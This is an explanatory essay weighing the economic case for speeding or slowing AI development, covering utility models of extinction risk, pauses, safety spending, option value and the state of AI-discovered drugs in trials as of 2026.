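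### How fast extra income loses value

The 40-year answer assumes *logarithmic utility*. Utility is economists' measure of how good a life is, and logarithmic utility means that every doubling of income improves life by the same amount. Going from $40 million a year to $80 million is as good as going from $40,000 to $80,000. Jones also considers people for whom each doubling adds only half as much as the last, or only a quarter. Economists describe these three cases with a number, *γ* (gamma), which is 1, 2 and 3 respectively.

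| *γ* | Best time to run the AI, at 1% yearly risk | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 | 2% |

A simpler gamble, invented for illustration, shows where the difference comes from. Suppose life at today's income is worth 6 units and death is worth zero. Using an AI would permanently give everyone a much higher income, but with a one-off risk *p* of killing them all. If they refuse to use it, their income never changes.

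With logarithmic utility, an income 50 times higher makes life worth 6 + ln 50 = 9.9 units. The gamble breaks even when (1 − *p*) × 9.9 = 6, which gives a risk of 39%. Now suppose that no income can make life worth more than 7 units. Even infinite wealth then adds only one unit to the current 6, so it can't justify a risk above one in seven, or about 14%. The table compares logarithmic utility with Jones's formula for *γ* = 2, which has this ceiling.

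| Income multiplied by | Highest acceptable risk, logarithmic utility | Highest acceptable risk, ceiling of 7 units |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 8% |
| 10 | 28% | 13% |
| 50 | 39% | 14% |
| 1 million | 70% | 14% |

The answers are close for a doubling of income and very far apart for a fiftyfold rise, so people's choices about ordinary sums of money are little help in choosing an assumption for the incomes AI might bring. With logarithmic utility, infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, and points to a large economics literature that focuses on a *γ* above 1. The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, puts the measured value at around 1.5. That would raise the ceiling to 8 units and the highest acceptable risk to one in four.

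A newer model depends on the same assumption. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, revised April 2026), Growiec and Prettner compare futures in which AI takes over the main decisions in the economy. In the best of these, output could eventually grow by roughly 20–30% a year, as computing power has. They find that if the risk of extinction can't be reduced to zero, a planner may still prefer not to build such an AI. That conclusion fails only if utility has no ceiling, and even then the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk.

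The economist Philip Trammell has argued that new products can raise the ceiling, according to Tom Houlden's forum post *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. Even an infinitely rich person could not have bought antibiotics a thousand years ago. If AI's inventions raised the ceiling from 7 units to 10, the highest acceptable risk in the example would rise from 14% to 40%. The promise of new kinds of goods is therefore a better argument for taking risks than the promise of more money to spend on existing ones.

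People with different incomes should also disagree. With *γ* = 2, someone who consumes half the US average values a year of life at only 2.5 times a year's consumption, because they need the money more. A 2% yearly risk is then as bad for them as losing 5% of their consumption, so they would want the AI to run, while the average American would want it off. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, Jones adds that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

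### When AI also saves lives

In Jones's second model, the planner chooses once between adopting AI for good and never adopting it. All the risk comes at the moment of adoption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting if AI raises growth to 10% or makes everyone infinitely rich at once, each with and without AI also halving the death rate.

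| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite income | Infinite income, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

For *γ* = 2, infinite income justifies a risk of only 7.1%, half the one in seven from the earlier example. The risk is lower because people who refuse AI still get richer at 2% a year and so gain much of the benefit.

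Halving the death rate matters far more than infinite wealth, because extra wealth eventually adds little to a life, while a second century of life can be as good as the first. Jones says that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both affect life expectancy. The planner in this model counts each future year for 2% less than the one before, half because of discounting and half because of deaths. Halving the death rate lowers this to 1.5%, which makes the whole future worth a third more. That gain would justify a 25% risk of extinction even if nobody got any richer.

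For anyone with a *γ* of 2 or 3, the economic case for taking a large risk depends almost entirely on the promised cures. If AI raised growth but left mortality unchanged, they should refuse a 5% chance of extinction.

Caring more about the distant future can make this planner accept either less risk or more, depending on how AI affects mortality. Jones lowers the discount rate until the future is almost undiscounted. With *γ* = 2 and infinite income, the acceptable risk then falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't affect mortality, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%.

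The 91% comes largely from population growth. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow half a percentage point faster forever, and the planner adds up everyone's utility. He says the effect doesn't depend on this growth, since it also appears when the same number of people are born each year. But in that example, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of at most 50%.

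harsimony objects to adding people up in this way, because a large enough promised population could justify almost any risk. In a version where AI doubles population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the acceptable risk is 52%. If the planner is strongly averse to gambling with the size of the population, it falls to 8%. At today's population, extra growth then counts for almost nothing, so that 8% comes from higher incomes. These are one blogger's rough calculations, but they show that Jones's planner is cautious about income and not at all cautious about numbers of people.

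Jones also acknowledges that his planner, like Bostrom's model, treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, so anyone who thinks the extinction risk is worse should accept less risk than his table allows.

### If the planner can wait for safer AI

Jones notes that it may be best to delay AI until further delay no longer makes it safer, but the planner in his model doesn't have that option. Houlden added that option to the model, along with ordinary growth of 2% a year whenever the AI is off.

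Ordinary growth already makes the planner more cautious. With *γ* close to 1, a 1% yearly risk and 10% growth, it shortens the best time to run the AI from 37 years to 15, which cuts the total risk of extinction from about 31% to 14%.

Houlden then tests a six-month pause that reduces the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, assuming AI will raise growth to 30%. The pause helps only if extra income loses value slowly and either the planner discounts the future very little or the pause cuts the risk to 0.9%. At best, it raises the discounted value of the future by 3.27%. Otherwise, it lowers that value by up to about 0.4%.

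The pause helps the planner who is less worried about risk because that planner would run this AI for longer, and so has much more risk to reduce. By Jones's original formula, a planner with logarithmic utility would run it for 80 years. A planner with *γ* = 2 would run it for only about five years, at a total risk of 5%, so making each year 10% safer would save half a percentage point.

When Houlden lets the planner choose the length of the pause, some of the best pauses are much longer. If safety work reduces the yearly risk by 10% a year, a five-year pause brings it from 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause to 0.27%. In his original table, the best choice was no pause at all in many cases where extra income loses value quickly. In August 2025, he reported an error in his code, which had compared each choice only with similar ones instead of comparing all of them. A search like that can reject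 a pause because a few months would do harm, and miss that ten years would help. With the corrected code, some pauses are worthwhile, but he left the old table in the post, so that table is not good evidence that a cautious planner would never pause.

The planner also wants to use AI for longer when it is safer. By Jones's formula with *γ* = 2 and 10% growth, reducing the yearly risk to 0.27% lengthens the best running time from 4.5 years to 17. Consumption then rises more than fivefold instead of by 57%, but the total risk stays at about 4% because the planner uses all of the extra safety to get richer. Whether a pause makes the world safer overall therefore also depends on what developers do when it ends.

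### Buying safety with money

A society could also reduce the risk by paying for more safety research while AI development continues. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates how much would be worth paying. US agencies value an average American's life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US output per person.

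In his main example, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction ten years from now, and research could remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's output would achieve half of that maximum reduction. The best plan is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. For the United States, this would be nearly $5 trillion a year. The calculation counts only people alive today.

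The best amount to spend depends on how much research can reduce the risk. If it could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, the best amount would be zero. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for the size of the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best amount averaged 8.1% of output, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, typically because the risk was small or hard to reduce. In slides from October 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, he called $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of US output, "easy to justify".

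Jones takes the pace of AI as given. If researchers could use that much money well, we could get some of the safety benefits of a slowdown without making patients wait. But money can't always replace time, for example when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

### When faster growth calls for slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, describe conditions under which society should adopt a more productive technology later, even though higher productivity usually seems like a reason to adopt it sooner.

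In their model, an old technology improves by 2% a year and a new one improves faster. Each industry chooses when to switch to the new one. There is a 20% chance that the new technology has disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the industries using the technology can't switch back. A more capable technology also does more damage.

Every year without a disaster is evidence that none is coming. The probability that one is coming falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to about 3% after 40. Industries should therefore adopt the technology gradually, starting where misuse would do the least harm. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

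Faster improvement lengthens the wait because the irreversible damage grows with the technology. At the 4% annual discount rate Acemoglu and Lensman use, a permanent harm that starts at one unit a year has a present value of about 71 units if it grows by 2.6% a year, and 500 if it grows by 3.8%. The benefits grow too, but most of them lie far in the future, so a delay at the start loses only a small share of them. In Bostrom's 2003 argument, longer-lasting benefits justified more waiting for much the same reason.

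The result reverses if a disaster would do less damage than the technology produces in benefits. Society would then eventually want the technology even after a disaster, and faster improvement would be a reason to adopt it sooner. The model also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate no matter how many industries use the technology. If they could learn only by using it, some early experiments might be worth the risk.

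These waiting times apply to using AI, not developing it, because the new technology in the model keeps improving whether or not anyone adopts it. The model also requires growth to stay below the 4% discount rate, so it doesn't apply to Jones's 10% growth. It is more useful for deciding how to restrict deployment. Companies that bear only part of the harm will adopt AI too soon, and a government could improve on this by letting low-risk industries use it freely while making the most dangerous ones wait.

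### When faster growth makes us safer

In Jones's model, the danger ends once the AI is turned off. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that technological stagnation can be dangerous too, because humanity already has technologies that could destroy it.

Suppose we are in a time of perils, with a 1% yearly risk of extinction that further progress will eventually bring close to zero. If this period lasts 50 years, the chance of extinction is 39%. If progress is twice as fast and the period lasts 25 years, the chance is 22%. If progress stops, the 1% yearly risk continues and we will almost certainly go extinct eventually. Faster progress reduces the total risk here even if it makes the next few years more dangerous, because we spend less time at each dangerous stage.

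But progress might never make the world safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect it to help because richer societies are willing to pay more for safety. They rely on the same feature of utility that made Jones's planner cautious. By his formula with *γ* = 2, avoiding a 0.1% chance of losing a year of life is worth 0.6% of a year's consumption to an average American today and 6.9% to someone ten times as rich. Risk could therefore rise while societies are poor and eager to grow, then fall as they get richer and take more care.

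According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, Thorstad objected to Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of this model because it assumed that consumption drives the risk, whereas the worst dangers plausibly come from new technology. In the newer model, technology itself raises the risk and policy can reduce it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this answers Thorstad's objection. Their argument still requires governments to act on their citizens' growing demand for safety, and they accept that faster growth could increase the risk if policy failed badly enough.

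The paper's argument about time applies to background risk. Transition risk is more like the risk of a single dangerous experiment. Ten experiments that each carry a 1% risk have a total risk of about 10%, whether we do them in one year or ten. If doing them quickly doubles the risk of each, the total is about 18%. In a passage quoted in the business essay *Strategy* (2026), the latest version of the paper also says that faster growth increases transition risk if the danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experiments.

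In that December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and "may easily be high". This is a good argument against stopping all technological progress, but we can't infer from it whether AI is now advancing slower or faster than the safest rate.

The argument for speed also assumes that all technologies accelerate together, including those that protect us. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, the dangerous technology speeds up while safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, and humanity's chance of long-term survival falls to zero. Amodei proposes the opposite change, slowing AI capabilities while safety work continues. The argument therefore counts against a slowdown that would also hold back safety research, but much less against the one Amodei proposes.

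## How much of the promised benefit has arrived, and what holds up the rest?

Real benefits take longer to arrive than in Bostrom's and Jones's models, where people live longer or get richer as soon as the AI succeeds. As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). Two years after *Machines of Loving Grace*, a Townhall columnist wrote that Americans were entitled to ask which diseases AI had cured. So far it has cured none, but a few drugs have come far enough to show which parts of drug development AI speeds up.

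### The drugs closest to patients

A new drug normally goes through three phases of human trials. In phase 1, researchers test its safety in 20 to 100 people. In phase 2, they give it to up to several hundred patients to look for signs that it works. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients.

Most AI drugs are still in early trials. The review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites a count of 75 AI drugs that had entered trials since 2015. Of these, 67 were still in trials in 2023, mostly in phases 1 and 2. By November 2026, at least two AI drugs were in phase 3 and a third was waiting for the FDA's decision, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

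AI did the most work on rentosertib, a pill from Insilico Medicine for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that kills many of the people who have it. Insilico's AI picked a protein called TNIK as the *target*, the molecule in the body that a drug acts on, and then designed a compound to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that this took about 18 months, and that 78 healthy volunteers then took part in a phase 1 trial.

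In the next trial, in China, researchers divided 71 patients equally between three doses and a placebo for 12 weeks, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 ml in patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20.3 ml in those on the placebo. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reported that side effects were about equally common in every group.

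This is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 people, so a few unusual patients could have shifted the averages. Singh (2026) says in *AI in drug discovery* that larger trials need to confirm the result. One began in September 2026, with about 320 patients who will take the drug or a placebo for a year. Its main results are due around October 2029.

The other phase 3 drug on the tracker is GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma that Generate Biomedicines says it optimised using AI. The company plans two trials of 786 people each, with results expected in late 2028 or early 2029.

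Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, has gone further. Its owner, the Japanese company Takeda, expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027. In two phase 3 trials, about 70% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11–13% on a placebo. In a separate trial, more than 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, over 2.5 times the share on Sotyktu, an approved rival (BioSpace, *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*).

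These are strong results, but it isn't clear how much credit AI should get. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered zasocitinib, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and the drug's target was already known. Nimbus's head of research says "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use" for a compound his company identified in 2020.

Patients also have alternatives. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) notes that the FDA has already approved another new pill, Icotyde, which completely cleared the skin of up to 32% of patients in its trials. Zasocitinib did so for 25% and 33% of patients in its first two trials. Comparisons between separate trials are unreliable, but if zasocitinib came a year late, many patients would lose only the difference between two good drugs. An estimate of the harm from delay should count that difference, not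 the drug's whole effect.

Other AI drugs have failed. Verge Genomics' treatment for the nerve disease ALS never got past an early trial, according to *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026). Recursion Pharmaceuticals dropped its leading AI-discovered drug in 2025 after early signs that it worked did not last. Such failures are normal. Regulators approve only about 12% of all drug candidates, a share that has hardly changed in decades, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*.

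### Better molecules, but still the wrong targets

AI-assisted drugs seem to pass phase 1 more often. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports a 75% success rate over the latest three years for those at small companies, well above that of comparable drugs developed without AI. In phase 2, the two groups did about equally well. Too few AI-assisted drugs have finished phase 3 to compare.

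Santoro (2026) explains this by distinguishing two reasons why drugs fail. The molecule may be flawed, for example because it is toxic or does not reach its target, or it may block its target as intended but have no effect on the disease. AI has become good at designing molecules, where the rules of chemistry are known and data are plentiful. It has made much less progress in finding the right targets, because scientists understand only fragments of how most diseases work.

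Even the phase 1 advantage may not come from AI. The cancer review cites critics who note that most AI drugs use familiar targets and familiar chemistry, which makes safety problems less likely whether or not AI designed the molecule.

It is unclear whether AI drugs pass phase 2 trials more often than other drugs. Santoro cites a Boston Consulting Group analysis that found about 40% of AI drugs pass, which he calls ordinary by historical standards. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* compares the same 40% with a current industry average of 29% and calls it an improvement. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a newer figure of 45%. The 40% came from companies that had completed only ten trials in total. If all ten had been phase 2 trials, the gap between 40% and 29% would be about one drug.

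The FDA's rough pass rates show why phase 2 matters so much. They are 70% for phase 1, 33% for phase 2 and 25–30% for phase 3, so about 6% of drugs pass all three. If every drug passed phase 1, where AI has so far helped most, the total would rise to only 9%. If every drug passed phase 2 instead, it would rise to 19%.

### From a discovery to a life saved

Amodei's promise of rapid cures also depends on the later steps. In June 2026, he estimated that a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process in the United States or Europe, and warned that AI would "jam or overload" that process unless governments reformed it. The table shows what better AI might do at each step.

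| Step | Usual time | What AI could shorten | What it could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and designing a molecule | 3–6 years | Most of it (18 months for rentosertib) | Finding out whether the target matters in real patients |
| Laboratory and animal safety tests | Varies | Tests that a reliable prediction could replace | Regulators' need to see that the predictions are reliable |
| Phase 1 | Several months | Choosing doses | Observing how people react |
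| Phase 2 | Several months to 2 years | Choosing patients; simulating part of the comparison group | Waiting for the disease to respond |
| Phase 3 | 1–4 years | Recruiting patients; finding early signs of a later benefit | Waiting for rare or slow side effects |
| Official review | About 4–6 months for zasocitinib, under priority review | Preparing and reading the documents | Deciding what risk is acceptable |
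| Manufacture, price and delivery | Varies | Designing factories; finding untreated patients | Building the factories, paying for treatment and staffing clinics |

A drug saves lives only when it reaches patients. Hepatitis C has been curable with a short course of pills for about a decade. A better drug would not help the many people who don't know they are infected, or those who can't get the existing pills.

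Time is also lost between the steps. Fifteen months passed between the publication of rentosertib's phase 2 results and the first dose in phase 3, nearly as long as it had taken to find the target and design the drug with AI.

Clinical development as a whole has not sped up so far. It took an average of 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 in 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). Recruiting patients took 16.3 months, up from 14.9. The article's author works for IQVIA, which sells help with running trials and so benefits if companies think they need it. Most drugs that finished in 2025 began their trials about a decade earlier, so these averages are weak evidence of what today's AI could do for a drug that starts now.

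Amodei argued in a 2024 essay that most trials are slow because the drugs barely work. Takeda's drug zasocitinib is a good test of that claim because its effect is very large. Researchers would usually need only about 20 patients in each group to tell a 70% success rate from a 12% one. But Takeda's application includes results from nearly 3,000 patients, and the FDA's decision will come about seven years after the compound was identified.

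Safety is one reason for such large trials. If a drug causes a serious side effect in one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one case is 2% when 20 people take it and 95% when 3,000 do. A cure that works in everyone would still need many patients, or a long time, to rule out harm of this kind. Doctors might reasonably accept a risk for a fatal disease that they would not accept for psoriasis, so Amodei's one-year trial is more plausible for pancreatic cancer than for a pill that healthy people take to slow ageing.

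AI could save more time if it could predict which drugs will fail. BioinvestGPT, a Danish company that tests drugs on simulated patients, gave Reuters its forecasts for several large trials before the results were known, and was right about five of the first six. It correctly predicted that a Novartis drug for muscular dystrophy would disappoint, but wrongly predicted that Novartis's heart drug pelacarsen would succeed. Guessing by coin toss would do at least this well about 11% of the time, so the record is promising but far too short to justify replacing human trials with these forecasts.

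### Proofs, software and profits

Mathematics has a much shorter path from discovery to result, and AI has advanced much further there. The Townhall column says unreleased systems from OpenAI and Anthropic have resolved hundreds of open problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by one such model under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

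"Resolved" is too strong a word for some of these results. Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, although people still need to confirm that the computer checked the right statement. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Even so, checking a proof doesn't require recruiting patients or waiting for side effects, as testing a drug does.

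In biology, results are harder to check and credit is harder to assign. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If that is true, a delay to Claude might have set science back much less than Anthropic's announcement suggested. Developing a treatment from an enzyme also takes a long time, as the history of CRISPR shows.

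AI's gains in software also shrink before they reach customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). Writing code, like designing a molecule for a drug, is only one step in making a product that people want.

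Large companies show a similar pattern. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Profit is an imperfect measure of benefit, because competition may force firms to pass the gains on to customers as lower prices or better service.

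Growth forecasts differ mainly because forecasters disagree about how far such obstacles will disappear. Daron Acemoglu's estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) is near the low end. He estimated that companies could profitably use AI for about 4.6% of tasks within ten years and would save about 14% of the cost of each. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.7% over the whole decade. Growiec and Prettner are at the high end, with growth of 20–30% a year.

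Acemoglu made his 4.6% estimate before AI agents could do long tasks alone, so it may be too low. But the explosive forecasts assume that AI will also do the work that now slows progress, including building factories and running experiments. A year's delay would cost less than a tenth of a percent of one year's output if Acemoglu is right, but it could cost a fifth or more if Growiec and Prettner's fastest case is right.

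### What the later steps do to the cost of delay

Delaying a discovery delays every step that must follow it, so slow trials do not by themselves reduce the harm of a pause in AI, though they are often given as a reason why a pause would do little harm. If a drug needs eight years of testing and AI discovers it in 2028 instead of 2027, patients get it in 2036 instead of 2035.

A shortage of places in trials is different. Suppose hospitals can test 80 drugs a year until 2032, when new trial centres open and raise the limit to 200. Researchers already propose 80 drugs a year, of which 10% work. A new AI model, due in 2029, would increase the number of proposals to 200. In another version, it would instead double the share that work to 20%. The table shows how many successful drugs patients would lose if the model came a year late. (The figures are invented.)

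| What the new model improves | Limit on trials until 2032 | Successful drugs lost |
|---|---|---|
| Number of drugs proposed | None | 12 |
| Number of drugs proposed | 80 a year | 0 |
| Share of drugs that work | 80 a year | 8 |

If the model only proposes more drugs, the extra ones would have waited until 2032 anyway, and there will be enough of them by then even if the model is late. But if it finds better drugs, each trial during the delay tests a worse drug than it could have, so some trials fail that would have succeeded, even though no hospital had a free trial place.

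Current evidence fits the case of more proposals somewhat better. AI designs molecules faster, but it hasn't clearly raised the share that work in patients. Trial recruitment is also slowing, which suggests that patients and trial staff are scarce. But the number of untested drugs hasn't surged yet. BioSpace's *Pharma Pipeline Stalls for First Time in Decades* reports that the total number of drugs in development fell in 2026, although the number in human trials grew.

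Delaying today's kind of AI progress would therefore probably harm patients less than delaying their treatments by the same amount. This may not be true of the "powerful AI" that Amodei expects, which would model diseases accurately enough to choose better targets. It might also shorten trials by predicting side effects or replacing some of the patients in comparison groups. Delaying that AI by a year would delay drugs that scientists had already discovered, as well as those the AI would have discovered.

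## How does doubt about the benefits change the case for speed?

AI has not yet cured a disease, so it is reasonable to doubt that more powerful AI will deliver everything its makers promise. Multiplying each benefit by its probability is a good start in accounting for this doubt. But the effect on the case for speed depends on the reason for the doubt, because some reasons to expect smaller benefits are also reasons to expect less danger.

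### The break-even cut in risk

If AI would eventually postpone 10% of deaths, a one-year delay to its benefits means that 6.2 million people die who would otherwise have lived longer. About 8.2 billion people are alive today, and the worst catastrophe would kill them all. The delay therefore breaks even if it reduces the chance of that catastrophe by

6.2 million ÷ 8.2 billion = 0.076%

or about 0.08 percentage points. If the benefits are only 30% likely to arrive, the expected loss falls to 1.86 million lives, and a cut of about 0.02 points is enough.

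Both figures are small. For someone who puts the risk at 10%, a year of safety work would need to remove less than a hundredth of that risk to justify the delay, even if the benefits were certain. The calculation counts all deaths equally and leaves out future generations. It also depends on the share of deaths that AI could postpone. If AI could postpone all of them, as Bostrom's model roughly assumes, the cut in risk needed to break even would be ten times as large, at 0.76 percentage points.

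### Doubts about power and doubts about delivery

In the 30% calculation, the benefits are uncertain but the risk is unchanged. However, an AI too weak to cure cancer is probably also too weak to take over the world. Jones calls the two possibilities "correlated", since the AI most likely to transform living standards is also the most likely to threaten our existence.

Suppose the benefits are 30% likely because there is only a 30% chance that AI will become powerful. A delay can then lead to deaths or prevent a catastrophe only if AI becomes powerful. The 30% applies to both the harm and the benefit of delay, so it cancels out. If AI does become powerful, the delay must still reduce the risk by 0.08 points to be worthwhile, as it would if the benefits were certain.

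The case for speed is weaker if AI becomes powerful but a shortage of places in clinical trials holds up the cures. AI would be just as dangerous, but delaying it may cause few extra deaths because patients would have had to wait anyway.

The table compares three cases using invented figures. It assumes that, if AI becomes powerful, a one-year delay reduces the risk of extinction by 0.05 percentage points, which saves 4.1 million lives on average.

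| Case | Lives lost to a one-year delay | Lives saved on average by the lower risk | What this implies for pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI stalls, so benefits and risk both shrink | 0.1 million | 0 | Little reason to slow down, and little to gain from hurrying |
| AI is powerful, but its benefits are held up | 1 million | 4.1 million | Slow down |
| AI is powerful, and its benefits come quickly | 6.2 million | 4.1 million | Keep going, unless a delay would cut the risk by more than 0.08 points |

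If the three cases have probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, a delay loses 2.3 million lives on average and saves 2.9 million, so it is worthwhile. Doubling the chance that AI stalls to 60%, and reducing the other two in proportion, lowers these figures to about 1.4 million and 1.6 million, so waiting is still better. But if the chance of a stall stays at 30% while quick benefits become 60% likely and delayed ones only 10%, a delay loses 3.9 million lives and still saves 2.9 million, so going ahead is better.

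Doubts about whether AI will become powerful therefore affect the best pace much less than doubts about how quickly its benefits will reach people. For example, the belief that medicine will take decades to use extremely capable AI is a strong reason to wait, while the belief that AI is overhyped is only a weak reason for or against a slowdown.

In 2026, AI agents were capable enough to break into Hugging Face before any AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval, which is some evidence for the second case. Hackers can use a new ability immediately, while a newly discovered drug still has to go through trials. This shows that some dangers can arrive before the largest benefits, but not that an AI capable of killing everyone would arrive long before one that could cure cancer.

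Greater benefits can also make safety more valuable. Growiec and Prettner calculate how much a planner would pay to remove the risk of extinction from AI. They find that the amount rises with the growth AI would bring, because there is more to lose.

### Forecasters who disagree

When experts disagree, policy should be tested against each forecast separately, because a pace that suits one forecast may be disastrous if another turns out to be right. Averaging the forecasts can describe a future that none of the experts expects. For example, the midpoint between Acemoglu's small productivity gain and the explosive growth in Growiec and Prettner's best case is growth of more than 10% a year, which neither forecast supports.

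The same is true of risk. With logarithmic utility, Jones's planner runs the AI for 40 years if the yearly risk is 1% and never switches it on if the risk is 2%. If two equally credible experts give these two risk estimates, a planner who can't tell who is right should run the AI for about seven years, which neither expert would recommend.

If the planner could first find out who was right, expected wellbeing would be about 5% higher, because the planner would run the AI for 40 years in one case and leave it off in the other. Disagreement therefore makes research into the risk more valuable, and waiting may be worthwhile if that research can settle the question. Waiting for the experts to agree would achieve nothing if they would still disagree in ten years.

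### Promises from people who sell AI

Developers know more about their systems than anyone else, but they have reasons to present them favourably. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) points out that private laboratories often disagree with regulators about how far to develop a technology, and so have little incentive to report their beliefs truthfully.

A company's promise is evidence only if the company would have been less likely to make it if it were false. Suppose we think cures within a decade are 30% likely, and that a company would promise them 90% of the time if they were coming and 60% of the time if they weren't. Its promise should then raise our estimate to 39%. If the company would make the promise whether or not cures were coming, our estimate should stay at 30%.

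The effect of doubt also depends on what the company may be exaggerating. If it exaggerates how capable its AI will be, we should lower our estimates of both the benefits and the danger, and the best pace may hardly change. But we should lower only our estimate of the benefits if it exaggerates how soon patients will be cured, and that makes waiting more attractive. Amodei's promise to investors of cures in "less than a decade" is partly a claim about how soon patients will be cured, which depends on trials and regulators that Anthropic doesn't control.

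Warnings from AI companies deserve similar scrutiny to their promises of benefits. A warning may cost a company sales, which makes it more credible, but it can also advertise how powerful the product is. *Robust Technology Regulation* does not rely on either promises or warnings. It proposes a fixed tax on risky research and a strict limit on experiments, so that a company that privately learns bad news still has good reason to stop.

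### The value of waiting to find out

Economists developed a way to value this kind of information for decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied irreversible choices. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Planners who keep the forest can still build the road if they learn that the forest is worth little, but once they build the road, they can't get the forest back if they learn that it was extremely valuable. Henry showed that planners who use only the average value of the forest will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

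*Option value* is what we gain by postponing an irreversible choice until we know more. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* measures it as the difference between the value of waiting and the value of the best choice we could commit to now.

Suppose an AI system has an 80% chance of being safe and a 20% chance of being dangerous. Launching a safe system is worth 100 units today but only 95 in a year, because some of the people it would have saved will have died by then. Launching a dangerous one loses 200 units whenever the launch happens. Never launching is worth zero.

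| Choice | If the system is safe (80%) | If it is dangerous (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 100 | −200 | 40 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then launch | 95 | −200 | 36 |
| Wait a year, learn which it is, and launch only if safe | 95 | 0 | 76 |

The option value is 36 units, the difference between 76 and 40. It comes entirely from being able to cancel the launch. If the year brings no information, waiting is worth 4 units less than launching now. But in this example, waiting is worthwhile if a year of study has at least a 10% chance of exposing a dangerous system.

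Learning about the benefits can also justify waiting, even if we learn nothing about the danger. Suppose a safe launch today would be worth either nothing or 200 units, with equal probability. The average is still 100, so launching now is still worth 40. If we wait a year and learn that there are no benefits, we cancel the launch. If we learn that the benefits are large, the launch is worth 0.8 × 190 − 0.2 × 200 = 112 units. Waiting is therefore worth 56 on average, 16 more than launching now.

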